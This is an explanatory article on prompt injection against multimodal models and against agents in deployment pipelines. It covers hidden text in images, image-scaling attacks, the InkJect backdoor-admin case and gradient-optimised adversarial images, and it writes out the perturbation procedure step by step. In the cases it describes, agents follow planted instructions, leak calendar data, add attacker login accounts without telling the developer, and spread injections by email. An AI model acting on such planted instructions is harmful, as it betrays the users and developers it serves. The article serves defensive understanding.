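# Prompt injection against multimodal language models, and the risk to agents that run deployment pipelines

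## What prompt injection is, and where agents and pipelines come in

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. The attacker puts instructions into material the model will read, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no authority to instruct it. The material can be a web page, an email, a document or a comment in source code. Multimodal models, such as those behind ChatGPT, also take images and sometimes sound or video, which can carry instructions too. The possible harm depends on what the software lets the model do. A chatbot that only answers questions can give a bad answer, while an agent, which is a language model running in a loop with tools, can send email, edit files or publish software.

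Suppose someone asks a model to summarise a web page, and the page's owner has added a sentence near the bottom asking language models to end every summary with the word "pineapple". An ordinary program would treat that sentence as data, like the rest of the page, but the model may well follow it. The user never wanted the word, and the page's owner had no authority to ask for it. This example is harmless, but the same method could deliver a request to forward the user's email.

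### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The sourdough page is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which the model reads the instruction in content it processes while working for someone else. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application's own input box. For example, a developer might build a translation tool by attaching whatever the user enters to a fixed prompt that asks for a French translation. A user who enters an instruction that contradicts the developer's, instead of text to translate, is injecting directly.

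In jailbreaking, the user is also the attacker, but tries to make the model drop the safety rules that its maker trained into it, such as the rule against explaining how to build a weapon.

| | Who supplies the text | What the text overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompt injection | The application's user | The developer's instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, through content the model reads | The instructions of the user and the developer |
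| Jailbreaking | The user | The model's safety training |

People in the field define prompt injection differently. Under the definition by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere, as worded in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, defines it more broadly. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and doesn't require an attacker. In one of its scenarios, a company puts an instruction in a job advert to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant who doesn't know about the instruction sets off the detector by polishing a résumé with a model.

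Willison's narrower usage suits software pipelines better. The person who runs an agent there usually has no interest in defeating the model's safety rules, and the danger comes from what other people have written. Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking think it means getting a chatbot to embarrass its vendor, and conclude that it is not their problem. The techniques do overlap, since an attacker can put jailbreak wording inside a web page.

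### The name and the first tests

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. He asked it to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a joke phrase. GPT-3 output the joke phrase. It did so again after Goodside added a long warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must go on translating. A day later, on 12 September, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. He also showed that a similar trick made the model print the developer's hidden prompt. Within days, users were attacking a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that answered any mention of remote work. They made it output nonsense, its own instructions and a threat against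 the president.

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, turned these anecdotes into a more systematic test that November. They built a framework for composing attack prompts and studied goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the model abandon its task and print a chosen phrase, and prompt leaking, in which the attacker gets it to reveal the application's instructions. According to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the model under attack was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and results were highly sensitive to details such as the delimiter characters around the user's text. The attack prompts were simple and handmade, and an attacker needed hardly any skill and no access to the model's weights.

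All of this was direct injection, where the attacker has to type the prompt themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks without that requirement. They argued that once an application fetches web pages or emails for the model to read, anyone who can write such a page or email can try to steer the model without access to the victim's account. They tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions in the page steered the chatbot, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. Prompts that Bing Chat refused when a user typed them worked when they were placed in a page.

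The paper uses worked examples to show that the attacks were possible, but it does not measure attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal). The result closest to software development was weak. Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in a code package to influence GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. This worked in small examples but was very sensitive to context and much less effective inside larger applications. At that time, Copilot completed lines and functions but did not run code on its own, as coding agents now do.

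The paper also contained an early example of an instruction hidden in an image, and by 2025 OWASP had included this possibility in its standard description of prompt injection. Under its entry LLM01, an injection need not be visible or readable to people, as long as the model processes it. One scenario in the entry places a malicious prompt in an image that accompanies harmless text. OWASP's next edition, from August 2026, again ranks prompt injection first. Invicti, a security vendor, reports in its summary of that edition that attacks using instructions in images, audio and video are increasingly workable and that few defences exist against them.

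OWASP ranks prompt injection first among LLM risks but concedes that it would not make the top ten if incident counts decided the order, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried. The ranking is therefore best read as practitioners' judgement of the danger, not a measure of how often the attack happens.

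### Why nothing separates instructions from data

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in numerical form. The sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any web page the model is given. In a multimodal model, it also includes images, converted into vectors. The model then predicts what should come next. Developers can mark which part came from whom, and the model's makers can train it to give some parts more weight. But the marks are themselves just input, and no component guarantees that the model will treat the web page only as data. Research that Willison describes found that models infer the source of a passage partly from its style, which an attacker controls.

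Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack that programmers can reliably prevent by keeping commands separate from data. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a site looks up a visitor's record by inserting the name the visitor typed into the middle of a command. An attacker can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, followed by a command that deletes the table of users. The database receives one string and executes all of it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately. The database software then treats whatever the visitor typed as a name, even if it looks like a command.

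In his first post, Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that text in the input field could still hijack it. The model did not preserve the separation made in the interface. A few days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post calling the two-slot solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

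Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached much the same view in December 2025 and also warned that the analogy with SQL injection can mislead. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) relays its argument that remedies for SQL injection enforce a separation between data and instructions, which a language model does not have. A team that treats prompt injection like SQL injection may therefore wait for a complete fix. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises treating the model as "inherently confusable" and using ordinary software to put hard limits on what the surrounding system can do.

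Not every injection works. A model can respond differently to the same input each time, and better training can make it follow planted instructions less often. But training doesn't give the assurance of a correctly written parameterised SQL query, which stops every malicious name. Even a well-trained model stops only some malicious pages, and an attacker can keep rewording a page that fails.

### The agent loop

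A model on its own produces only output. To turn output into action, developers wrap the model in a harness, the software that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. The two work in a loop:

1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, the user's task and the results of any earlier steps.
2. The model produces an output. This is either a final answer or a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs ("read this file", "fetch this address").
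3. The harness checks whether its rules permit the call and, if so, runs it.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and goes back to the model.

Indirect injection enters at the last step. Suppose a developer asks an agent why a test is failing. The model requests a file, and the harness reads it and adds its full text to the context, alongside the developer's request. If the file contains a planted instruction, the model's next tool call may follow that instruction instead of the developer's request. This call looks like any other to the harness because it comes from the same model in the same format.

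Greshake and colleagues built a small version of such a system before commercial ones were common. They gave a GPT-4 chat application mock tools for searching, reading web pages, handling email, looking up contacts and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content and touched no real system. A planted email made the application send the same injection to people in the address book, as a computer worm would. In another demonstration, the injected model saved part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, the application behaved normally until a user asked it to look up the last conversation, which brought the notes back into the context and restarted the attack. If the loop includes memory, a single exposure can therefore affect later sessions.

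### The parts of a deployment pipeline

Software teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Anyone can usually read a public project's repository, and a stranger who wants to fix a bug can submit a pull request, which is a proposed change with a title, a description and the altered files. A maintainer reviews it and either merges it into the project or rejects it.

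Most projects automate the work around code changes with a deployment pipeline, which engineers call CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment). The pipeline starts when someone opens or merges a pull request. It runs on a machine called a runner, often a temporary one supplied by a hosting company. The runner fetches the code, builds the program and tests it. If the change is going out to users, a further step uploads the finished package to a public registry or installs the new version on the company's servers.

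Those last operations need proof of identity, so the pipeline holds secrets such as access tokens and API keys. A secret used to publish releases is valuable to an attacker, who can use it to upload code that everyone who installs the package will run.

Teams now run agents in these pipelines. An agent on a runner might review each pull request, sort incoming bug reports or try to repair a failing test. It has to read the title, description, changed files and comments to do the job. It may also load the repository's agent instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, for guidance about the project. Strangers can write much of this material, and the pipeline's triggers and permissions determine whether their text reaches an agent that also holds secrets.

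### The lethal trifecta

Willison's 2025 post describes a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities that together leave an agent open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (including images), and a way to communicate externally. Each capability is ordinary by itself, and most useful assistants need at least two. When an agent has all three, an attacker can plant text instructing it to fetch the private data and send it to them.

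Willison supports this with a list of products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by closing the outgoing channel. The models could presumably still follow planted instructions afterwards, but they had no way to send out the data they collected. This fix may not protect users who combine tools from several vendors, since the combination can open a new channel that no single vendor controls.

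One of Willison's cases comes close to a pipeline. GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, offers a connector that lets agents use its service through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. An agent could use that one connector to read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests that outsiders could see. Coding agents on a programmer's own computer can be in the same position. In a demonstration he summarises, the security firm PromptArmor planted instructions in an online integration guide, which led Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect credentials and code from the workspace and send them out through its browser.

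An agent in a deployment pipeline can meet all three conditions in an ordinary setup. Its private data are the secrets on the runner and any private code it can reach, and the untrusted content is the pull request it has to review. Its outgoing channel may be the runner's internet connection, or only the permission to post a public comment, which a reviewing agent needs to report its findings. Removing any one of the three blocks this route to theft. For example, if an agent reviews strangers' code on a runner with no secrets or private files, there is little for an attacker to steal.

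The trifecta is a test for data theft, but pipelines also face sabotage. An agent with permission to merge changes or start a release can put an attacker's code into a product without sending any data out. Such an agent meets only two of Willison's three conditions but is still dangerous. The NCSC's rule also covers this case, because it defines the worst outcome of an injection as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

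## Instructions written into images, readable and hidden

Images count as untrusted content in Willison's lethal trifecta, and the simplest way to plant an instruction in one is to write it as text. A multimodal model can read a sign in a photograph, a caption on a chart or a line of pale text in the corner of a screenshot. The way the image is processed before it reaches the model partly determines whether the model reads the words and whether it then follows them.

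### From pixels to vectors

An image file holds a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Software around the model usually resizes this grid, because the model accepts only certain sizes or because large images require more computation. A vision encoder then turns the resized image into vectors.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. Its encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch starts as 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder converts these into one vector, adds information about the patch's position, and passes all 576 vectors through a series of attention layers, where each vector picks up information from the others. This lets the encoder recognise a letter that straddles two patches or a word that runs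 across ten. A small network called the projector then converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for its text tokens. The 576 results go into the model's input sequence alongside the tokens of the user's question.

LLaVA-NeXT, the next version, handles larger images by cutting them into tiles. It splits a 672 by 672 pixel image into four tiles of 336 by 336 pixels, the input size of the previous version, and also encodes a shrunken copy of the whole image, which gives 5 × 576 = 2,880 vectors. This preserves more detail, including smaller text.

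Neither version has a separate component for reading text. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) describes how developers typically train such encoders on pairs of images and captions, so that an image and its caption end up with similar vectors. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shopfront. The encoder therefore learns to read to some extent, and a picture of a word can end up with a vector close to that of the word itself.

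None of the vectors records who wrote the words in the picture. Suppose two scans of an invoice have identical pixels, but the user wrote "urgent" on one and the supplier wrote it on the other. The encoder uses only pixel values and positions, so it produces the same 576 vectors for both. The harness can add a text label stating that the image came from an email, but this label covers the whole image, and a single screenshot may contain the user's own notes beside a stranger's comment. As with text, the model may also give the label too little weight.

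Resizing limits how small an attacker can make the text. If software shrinks a photograph from 3,000 pixels wide to 336, a letter 28 pixels tall ends up about 3 pixels tall, which leaves the encoder little detail. A person could easily read the same letter in the original. Shrinking an image can also reveal text that a person cannot see at full size.

An image can carry an instruction without containing any words. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, used picture puzzles made of emoji-like symbols. In one, a printer, a waving person and a globe stood for "print hello world", a standard beginner's program, and the model worked out the phrase and acted on it. Other puzzles led to commands that read or deleted files. NVIDIA connects this to "early fusion" models such as Meta's Llama 4, which place image and text vectors in one shared space. Software that searches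 images for suspicious words would find none in such a puzzle.

### The first demonstrations

OpenAI released CLIP, the encoder that LLaVA later adopted, in January 2021. CLIP scores how well an image matches each of several captions. That March, OpenAI researchers showed CLIP a photograph of a green apple with a handwritten label reading "iPod". CLIP gave "iPod" a score of over 99 per cent, whereas without the label it scored "Granny Smith" at about 86 per cent. The researchers called this a typographic attack. CLIP doesn't follow instructions, so the most an attacker could do was change its answer. A multimodal model passes the encoder's output to a language model, where the same kind of writing can work as an instruction.

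ChatGPT began accepting images in September 2023, through a model named GPT-4V. Within weeks, users were testing it with instructions written into images, and Willison collected several of their results in October. In the simplest, a picture contained an instruction to stop describing it and say hello, and ChatGPT did so. The security researcher Johann Rehberger made an image whose text led ChatGPT to send information from the conversation to a server he controlled. Goodside, who had carried out the French translation tests on GPT-3 a year earlier, uploaded an image that looked like an empty white square but contained off-white text. When he asked about the image, ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions by replying that it didn't know what the image was and mentioning a sale at a cosmetics chain.

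People posted these conversations because the attacks worked, so they don't indicate how often such attacks fail. They did establish that GPT-4V could read text that a person would probably overlook, and could follow it instead of the question its user had typed.

Models released over the following year had the same weakness. Schneider's *Multimodal prompt injection* describes a 2025 *Nature Communications* study in which Clusmann and colleagues placed instructions in medical images used in cancer care. Every model they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in 2024) and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, produced harmful diagnostic output for at least some of the 594 attack samples. A doctor who uploads a scan has no reason to check it for written instructions and may not notice them anyway.

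### Reading an instruction is different from following it

In a small experiment, Zhu tested separately whether models could read instructions in an image and whether they would follow them. He took a picture of a tiger, added text telling the model to say hello instead of describing the image, and asked several models what the picture showed. In a second version, the text told the model to answer as if the tiger were a cat. He also asked each model what text was in the image, and all of them could read it. The smaller models, from PaliGemma with 3 billion parameters to a LLaVA model with 32 billion, did not follow the instructions. LLaVA-NeXT with 72 billion parameters, Qwen-VL-Max and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o all followed the instruction to say hello, but only the two OpenAI models also answered as if the tiger were a cat.

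In this test, the more capable models were easier to mislead. A single tiger image is weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense. The attack works only if the model can both read the text and act on it, and acting on it depends on the same general skill at following instructions that makes larger models more useful.

Zhu then ran a larger test on LLaVA-NeXT-72B with 500 photographs of cats and dogs. The model had to pick the animal's breed from four options, and it chose correctly 91.0 per cent of the time without an attack. For the attack, Zhu picked one of the three wrong breeds at random and added text to the photograph telling the model to name that breed. The letters differed only slightly from the background. Zhu let each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8, 16 or 32 steps from the original.

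| Largest change to any colour value | Model names the attacker's breed, one copy of the text | Model names the attacker's breed, best layout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 steps | 26.6% | 37.6% |
| 16 steps | 48.6% | 65.4% |
| 32 steps | 69.4% | 76.6% |

At the highest limit, the model answered wrongly for 77.0 per cent of the photographs and gave the breed named in the text for 76.6 per cent. Almost every mistake was therefore the one the attacker wanted, which shows that the model was reading the text and following it. If the faint letters had only made the breeds harder to identify, the mistakes would have been spread over all three wrong breeds.

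The right-hand column gives the best result from several font sizes and numbers of copies, so an attacker who cannot test layouts beforehand should expect less success. The multiple-choice question also made the attack easier, because the answer the attacker wanted was already among the user's four options. Getting an agent to take an action its user never mentioned is harder, and a test with cat and dog breeds doesn't measure how often that would succeed. Faint writing still did far better than the perturbations Zhu computed using a smaller model (see the next section), which produced the attacker's breed for at most 12.6 per cent of the photographs.

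### The cost of hiding the text

Text in an image that is harder for people to see is usually harder for a model to read too, so an attacker who wants to fool both faces a trade-off. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on GPT-4-turbo in *Image-based Prompt Injection*. Their attack was black-box, meaning that they submitted images and read the answers but had no access to the model's weights. They used photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and wrote 12 versions of an instruction to ignore the scene and output a fixed string of letters. They counted an attempt as successful if the model did so.

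They first made no attempt to hide the text, writing each version across the middle of the picture in bright purple. The least effective version succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts and two succeeded every time. The researchers then shrank the purple letters, using the eight versions that had succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. Out of 800 attempts at each size, the smallest letters produced no successes, a middle size produced 80 and the largest produced 303, or about 38 per cent. Even the largest of these sizes was well below the size the first test started from.

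The next test used letters that nearly matched their background in colour. One method blended each pixel of the text into the pixel beneath it. This hid the writing best, but the attack never succeeded in more than 10 per cent of attempts, apparently because the model could no longer make out the letters. Using a single colour for all the letters, slightly brighter than the area around them, raised the success rate to 41 per cent with the researchers' standard wording. Adding a phrase that named the objects in the photograph raised it to 64 per cent, the best result for low-contrast text. The colour, position and brightness were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the wording alone. Many of the failures with the standard wording must therefore have been cases where the model could read the text but did not follow it.

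Several features of the test limit what the 64 per cent figure can support. The model received only the image, with no user question or task, so the planted instruction was the only request it had. Following that instruction is much less surprising than abandoning an assigned task. The paper dates from March 2026, but OpenAI introduced the model tested, GPT-4-turbo, in November 2023, and several generations of models have since replaced it. The sample was probably small too. The 800 attempts were spread over eight wordings, or 100 each, which would mean only 20 photographs at the five runs per image that the researchers describe. They report no test of whether people noticed the text, so "stealth" here means low contrast in the researchers' own judgement. Nagaraja and colleagues expect the attack to work on other models that can read text in images, but they tested only one.

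### Newer models and poor viewing conditions

*Reading Between the Pixels*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests for testing safety training, and rendered them as images. They varied the letter height from 6 to 28 pixels and also rotated the images, blurred them, added noise or changed the contrast. The text was meant to get past the model's safety training, so the test is closer to jailbreaking than to the breed-naming attack. It is still useful here because it measures how the same words perform as typed text and as an image.

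Requests in images were much less effective than typed requests against two of the models. Typed requests succeeded against GPT-4o 36 per cent of the time, and the same requests in images 8 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 47 and 22 per cent. Mistral's and Qwen's models had about the same rate for both. An attacker who can choose would therefore do better with typed text against GPT-4o or Claude, as long as no filter checks the text first.

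The result for Qwen's model also qualifies Zhu's finding about size. That model has only 4 billion parameters, fewer than most of the models that ignored the text on the tiger, yet attacks through images worked about as well on it as attacks through text. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the small models in Zhu's test may have ignored the instruction because of their age and training rather than their size. If so, choosing a small model would give little protection today.

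The attacks' success depended heavily on viewing conditions. Letters 6 pixels high hardly ever worked, and success peaked at medium sizes. Heavily degrading the image, such as with strong blur, cut success rates by between 34 and 96 per cent. Rotating the image halved the success rate of attacks on Mistral but made no difference for GPT-4o, so a filter that tilts every incoming image would help only Mistral.

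The researchers also tried to predict which images would work. Using two separate embedding models, which convert both text and pictures into vectors, they measured the distance between each image's vector and the vector for the text it contained. The greater this distance, the less often the attack succeeded. The correlation ranged from −0.71 to −0.93 across the four models, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This fits the account of the encoder given above, in which a picture of a sentence works as an instruction to the extent that its vectors resemble those of the sentence itself. An attacker could therefore use freely available models to estimate how well an image will work before sending it to the target.

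### Text that appears when the image shrinks

In all these attacks, the text is present in the picture the user sees, even if it is faint. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker instead prepares a large image in which the text is not visible. The text appears only when software shrinks the image to the size the model accepts, before passing it to the model.

This works because many methods of shrinking an image do not give every pixel equal weight. Suppose a program reduces an image from 1,344 by 1,344 pixels to 336 by 336. Each block of 4 by 4 pixels in the original has to become a single pixel. Take a block in which fifteen pixels are white (255) and one is black (0):

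| | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| 255 | 255 | 0 | 255 |
| 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

The fastest method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other fifteen. If the program keeps the black one, the shrunken image gets a fully black pixel. A more careful method averages all sixteen, which gives (15 × 255 + 0) ÷ 16 ≈ 239, a very light grey.

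A person looking at the full-size image sees roughly the average of the block, which is almost white, because the eye blends pixels this small. With the picking method, the model gets black. An attacker who knows which pixel the program picks can set that pixel in every block and so control the whole small image, while the other fifteen pixels in each block show an innocent picture. Averaging removes this advantage. The attacker would have to blacken twelve of the sixteen pixels to get a dark average, say 64, and then the person would see a dark block too.

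Commercial software mostly uses methods between these two. Bicubic interpolation, a common one, calculates each new pixel from sixteen original pixels but gives some much more weight than others. An attacker can concentrate changes on the pixels with the most weight. This is harder than in the toy example and leaves more visible traces, so it works best where the original picture has large dark areas. Graphics libraries also implement the same method in slightly different ways, so an image prepared for one product may not work in another.

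The idea is older than multimodal chatbots. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* traces it to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig in Germany. The targets then were image classifiers that required every picture to be the same size, and an attacker could use scaling to make a classifier identify a different object or to corrupt its training data. Against a multimodal model, the shrunken picture can contain a written instruction.

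The security research and consulting firm Trail of Bits applied the method to commercial products in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025). The researchers first had to work out how each product shrank images, by submitting test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles and studying the distortions in the results. They then made the attack work on Google's Gemini (through its web interface and its API), Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, which is not a Google product.

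In their most serious demonstration, the researchers connected Zapier, a service that links applications, to the Gemini command-line tool, an agent that programmers run in a terminal. A user gave the tool an image that looked harmless. When the software shrank the image, the hidden instruction became readable, and the agent used Zapier to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. None of these steps required approval. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* points out that someone working at a command line may never see the shrunken image. Vertex AI Studio displays the large version, while the model receives the small one.

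According to the podcast Daily Security Review, Google objected that the attack needs non-default settings, such as automatic approval of tool calls. Trail of Bits describes its set-up as a default configuration. Both can be true, because Google was referring to its Gemini tool and Trail of Bits to the Zapier connector. The connector's default configuration marks it as trusted in the Gemini tool's settings, which turns off the tool's requests for confirmation. A user who follows Zapier's standard instructions could therefore lose a protection that Google relied on.

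Google's objection applies to the calendar theft, not the scaling attack itself. Requiring approval would have let the user stop the email, but only if they noticed something wrong with the request. The model would still have received and followed an instruction that the user could not see. An agent in a deployment pipeline normally runs unattended, so its operators have to decide in advance which tool calls to allow.

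Trail of Bits recommends that developers stop shrinking images and limit the size of uploads instead. If a product has to shrink them, it should show users the version that the model receives. The firm advises against relying on whichever shrinking method seems safest, since attackers are not limited to the three common ones it studied. It considers requiring confirmation for sensitive tool calls the strongest defence, because this also protects against instructions that arrive by other routes.

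The firm reports which products it attacked successfully but gives no success rates, and products may have changed their image processing since August 2025. Low-contrast attacks force the attacker to choose between hiding the text and keeping it readable. This attack avoids that choice because the person and the model receive different images, so the text can be invisible in one and clear in the other. Any measured trade-off between visibility and success therefore applies only when both receive the same image.

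### InkJect and the extra administrator

In July 2026 the AI security company DeepKeep publicised an attack it named InkJect, in which the agent retrieves the image itself, whereas the user in the Trail of Bits demonstration had to supply it. An attacker places an image containing hidden instructions in a public code repository. When a developer asks a model to build something using that repository, the model retrieves the image along with the other files, and the instructions enter its context. The image can look blank to a person.

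Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, gives an account close to the company's announcement. In one test, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. The model added the page but also built a member login system with administrator credentials that would give the attacker full access to the site. The developer got no sign that the model had done more than they asked. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, a Russian report based on DeepKeep's blog post, describes a slightly different case. The user asks the model to deploy a website from a public repository, and the model creates an administrator account with login details chosen by the attacker. The site works normally, and the extra account remains. The two reports may describe different tests or the same one.

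Either version is a kind of sabotage that the lethal trifecta does not cover, because the model needs no outgoing channel. The attacker can simply log in later through the site's normal login page.

DeepKeep tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Antipov, all four followed the hidden instructions, both when the text nearly matched its background and when it was distorted. Davison adds that success rates varied between the models, but neither article gives the rates or the number of attempts. DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic about its findings, and neither article includes a reply from them.

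A vendor's test like this can show that an attack is possible. If each of the four models, all far more recent than GPT-4-turbo, followed a hidden instruction even once, then none of them reliably ignores such instructions. But the test can't show how likely an attack is to succeed against a particular team. Estimating that would require knowing how many attempts DeepKeep made, how many images it tried and discarded, what instructions the harness gave the model, and which actions the harness allowed without approval. DeepKeep also has a commercial interest in the results. Its chief technology officer concludes from them that companies need purpose-built security for AI, which DeepKeep sells. This interest doesn't imply that the demonstration is false, but it is a reason to want the numbers and an independent repetition.

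The company claims that the models would have refused the same instructions as ordinary text. *Reading Between the Pixels* found the opposite tendency in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which complied with harmful requests less often when they arrived as images. These findings could both be true, because the ICLR researchers used requests that safety training is meant to block in any form, such as requests for dangerous information. A request to add a login system is normal work for a coding agent, and the model has no reason to refuse it unless it recognises that the developer didn't ask for it. Defences against prompt injection try to catch such requests by where they come from and how they are worded, but some check only text, so it is plausible that an image gets past them more easily. To test this, someone would have to run the same agent many times on the same repository, with the same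 instruction in a text file for some runs and in an image for others, and publish both success rates.

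## Images and sounds altered by optimisation

An attacker can compute a perturbation, a pattern of small changes to an image's colour values that pushes the model towards a chosen output. Unlike the images in the previous section, the altered image needs no writing or symbols for the model to read, and to a person it looks much like the original. The same approach works on sound.

### The optimisation problem

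*Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the problem clearly, though it uses the method to protect private photographs. In the following description, x is the original image, q is the user's question and δ is the perturbation, which holds one number for each colour value in the image. The attacker picks a response R and looks for the δ that makes the model most likely to produce R given q and the altered image x + δ.

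A language model writes R one token at a time, from t₁ to tᵣ, and gives each token a probability that depends on everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. Products of many small numbers are awkward to optimise, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and reverse the sign. The result is the loss, which falls as R becomes more likely:

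L(δ) = −log p(t₁ | x + δ, q) − log p(t₂ | x + δ, q, t₁) − … − log p(tᵣ | x + δ, q, t₁, …, tᵣ₋₁)

Suppose R has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. The response then has a probability of 0.05 and a loss of about 3.0. If a perturbation raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.16.

Without a limit on δ, the attacker could replace the whole picture. The usual limit caps the change to each colour value at some ε, so that |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i. Researchers often rescale colours from 0–255 to 0–1, so they write a cap of 8 brightness levels as 8/255. Under that cap, a red value of 120 can become any value from 112 to 128. Zhu set the same kind of limit for his faint letters.

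Eight levels is very little, but the cap applies to each value separately, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. If moving one value by one level lowered the loss by only 0.00001, moving all of them by eight levels in the right directions would lower it by about 12. Real models don't respond this evenly, because the effect of one change depends on the others. The attacker therefore takes small steps and recalculates after each one:

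1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Run the model on x + δ and compute the gradient g, which gives, for each colour value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Cut back any change that exceeds ε, then return to step 2.

Each round replaces δ with clip(δ − α · sign(g)), where sign keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient g, and clip enforces the cap. Shao and colleagues found that a step size α of about 0.005 to 0.007 on the 0–1 scale, or between one and two brightness levels, worked best. A value that keeps moving in the same direction therefore reaches a cap of 8 levels within about seven rounds, and later rounds mostly change which values go up and which go down. One image took them about 10 minutes on a graphics processor when they knew the question in advance, and about 46 minutes when they did not.

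The attacker computes the gradient by working backwards through the model's weights, so this is a white-box attack. It suits images better than text because an attacker can raise a pixel's brightness slightly and measure the effect, but cannot move a word slightly towards another word.

The attacker also needs to know q for this formula, but someone who posts an image online usually can't know what a user will ask about it. The attacker can instead average the loss over many sample questions. Shao and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5, with a refusal as the chosen response. A perturbation optimised over 50 general questions made the model refuse 88 per cent of the questions from a standard test collection. An older method, which they adapted to produce refusals but which used no sample questions, made it refuse 2 per cent.

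### From fixed sentences to slanted answers

*(Ab)using Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multimodal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of optimisation to indirect prompt injection. The perturbation made the model output a fixed string containing an instruction, which the model followed once its output became part of its context. A user could catch the attack by reading the first reply, where the instruction appeared. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2023 paper, describes the earlier work as a set of examples without systematic evaluation.

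*Image Hijacks*, by Bailey, Ong, Russell and Emmons, followed in the same year and also included attacks that force the model to output a fixed string. A user would soon notice such an attack, because the model gives the same reply to different questions. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram from a research paper. With a string attack in the image, LLaVA replied that the paper was excellent both when asked whether it was good and when asked to explain a term.

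A self-interpreting image contains a hidden "meta-instruction" that sets the slant, style or sentiment of a model's answers. The answers are meant to arouse no suspicion, so they still fit the picture and the question. In one example, a user shows LLaVA a chart of a falling share price and asks how the drop might affect investors' confidence. Given the original chart, the model answers that confidence could suffer. When the chart carries a meta-instruction to be positive, the model describes the drop as a chance to buy cheaply. Other versions of the chart make it recommend a particular investment or insert a link chosen by the attacker.

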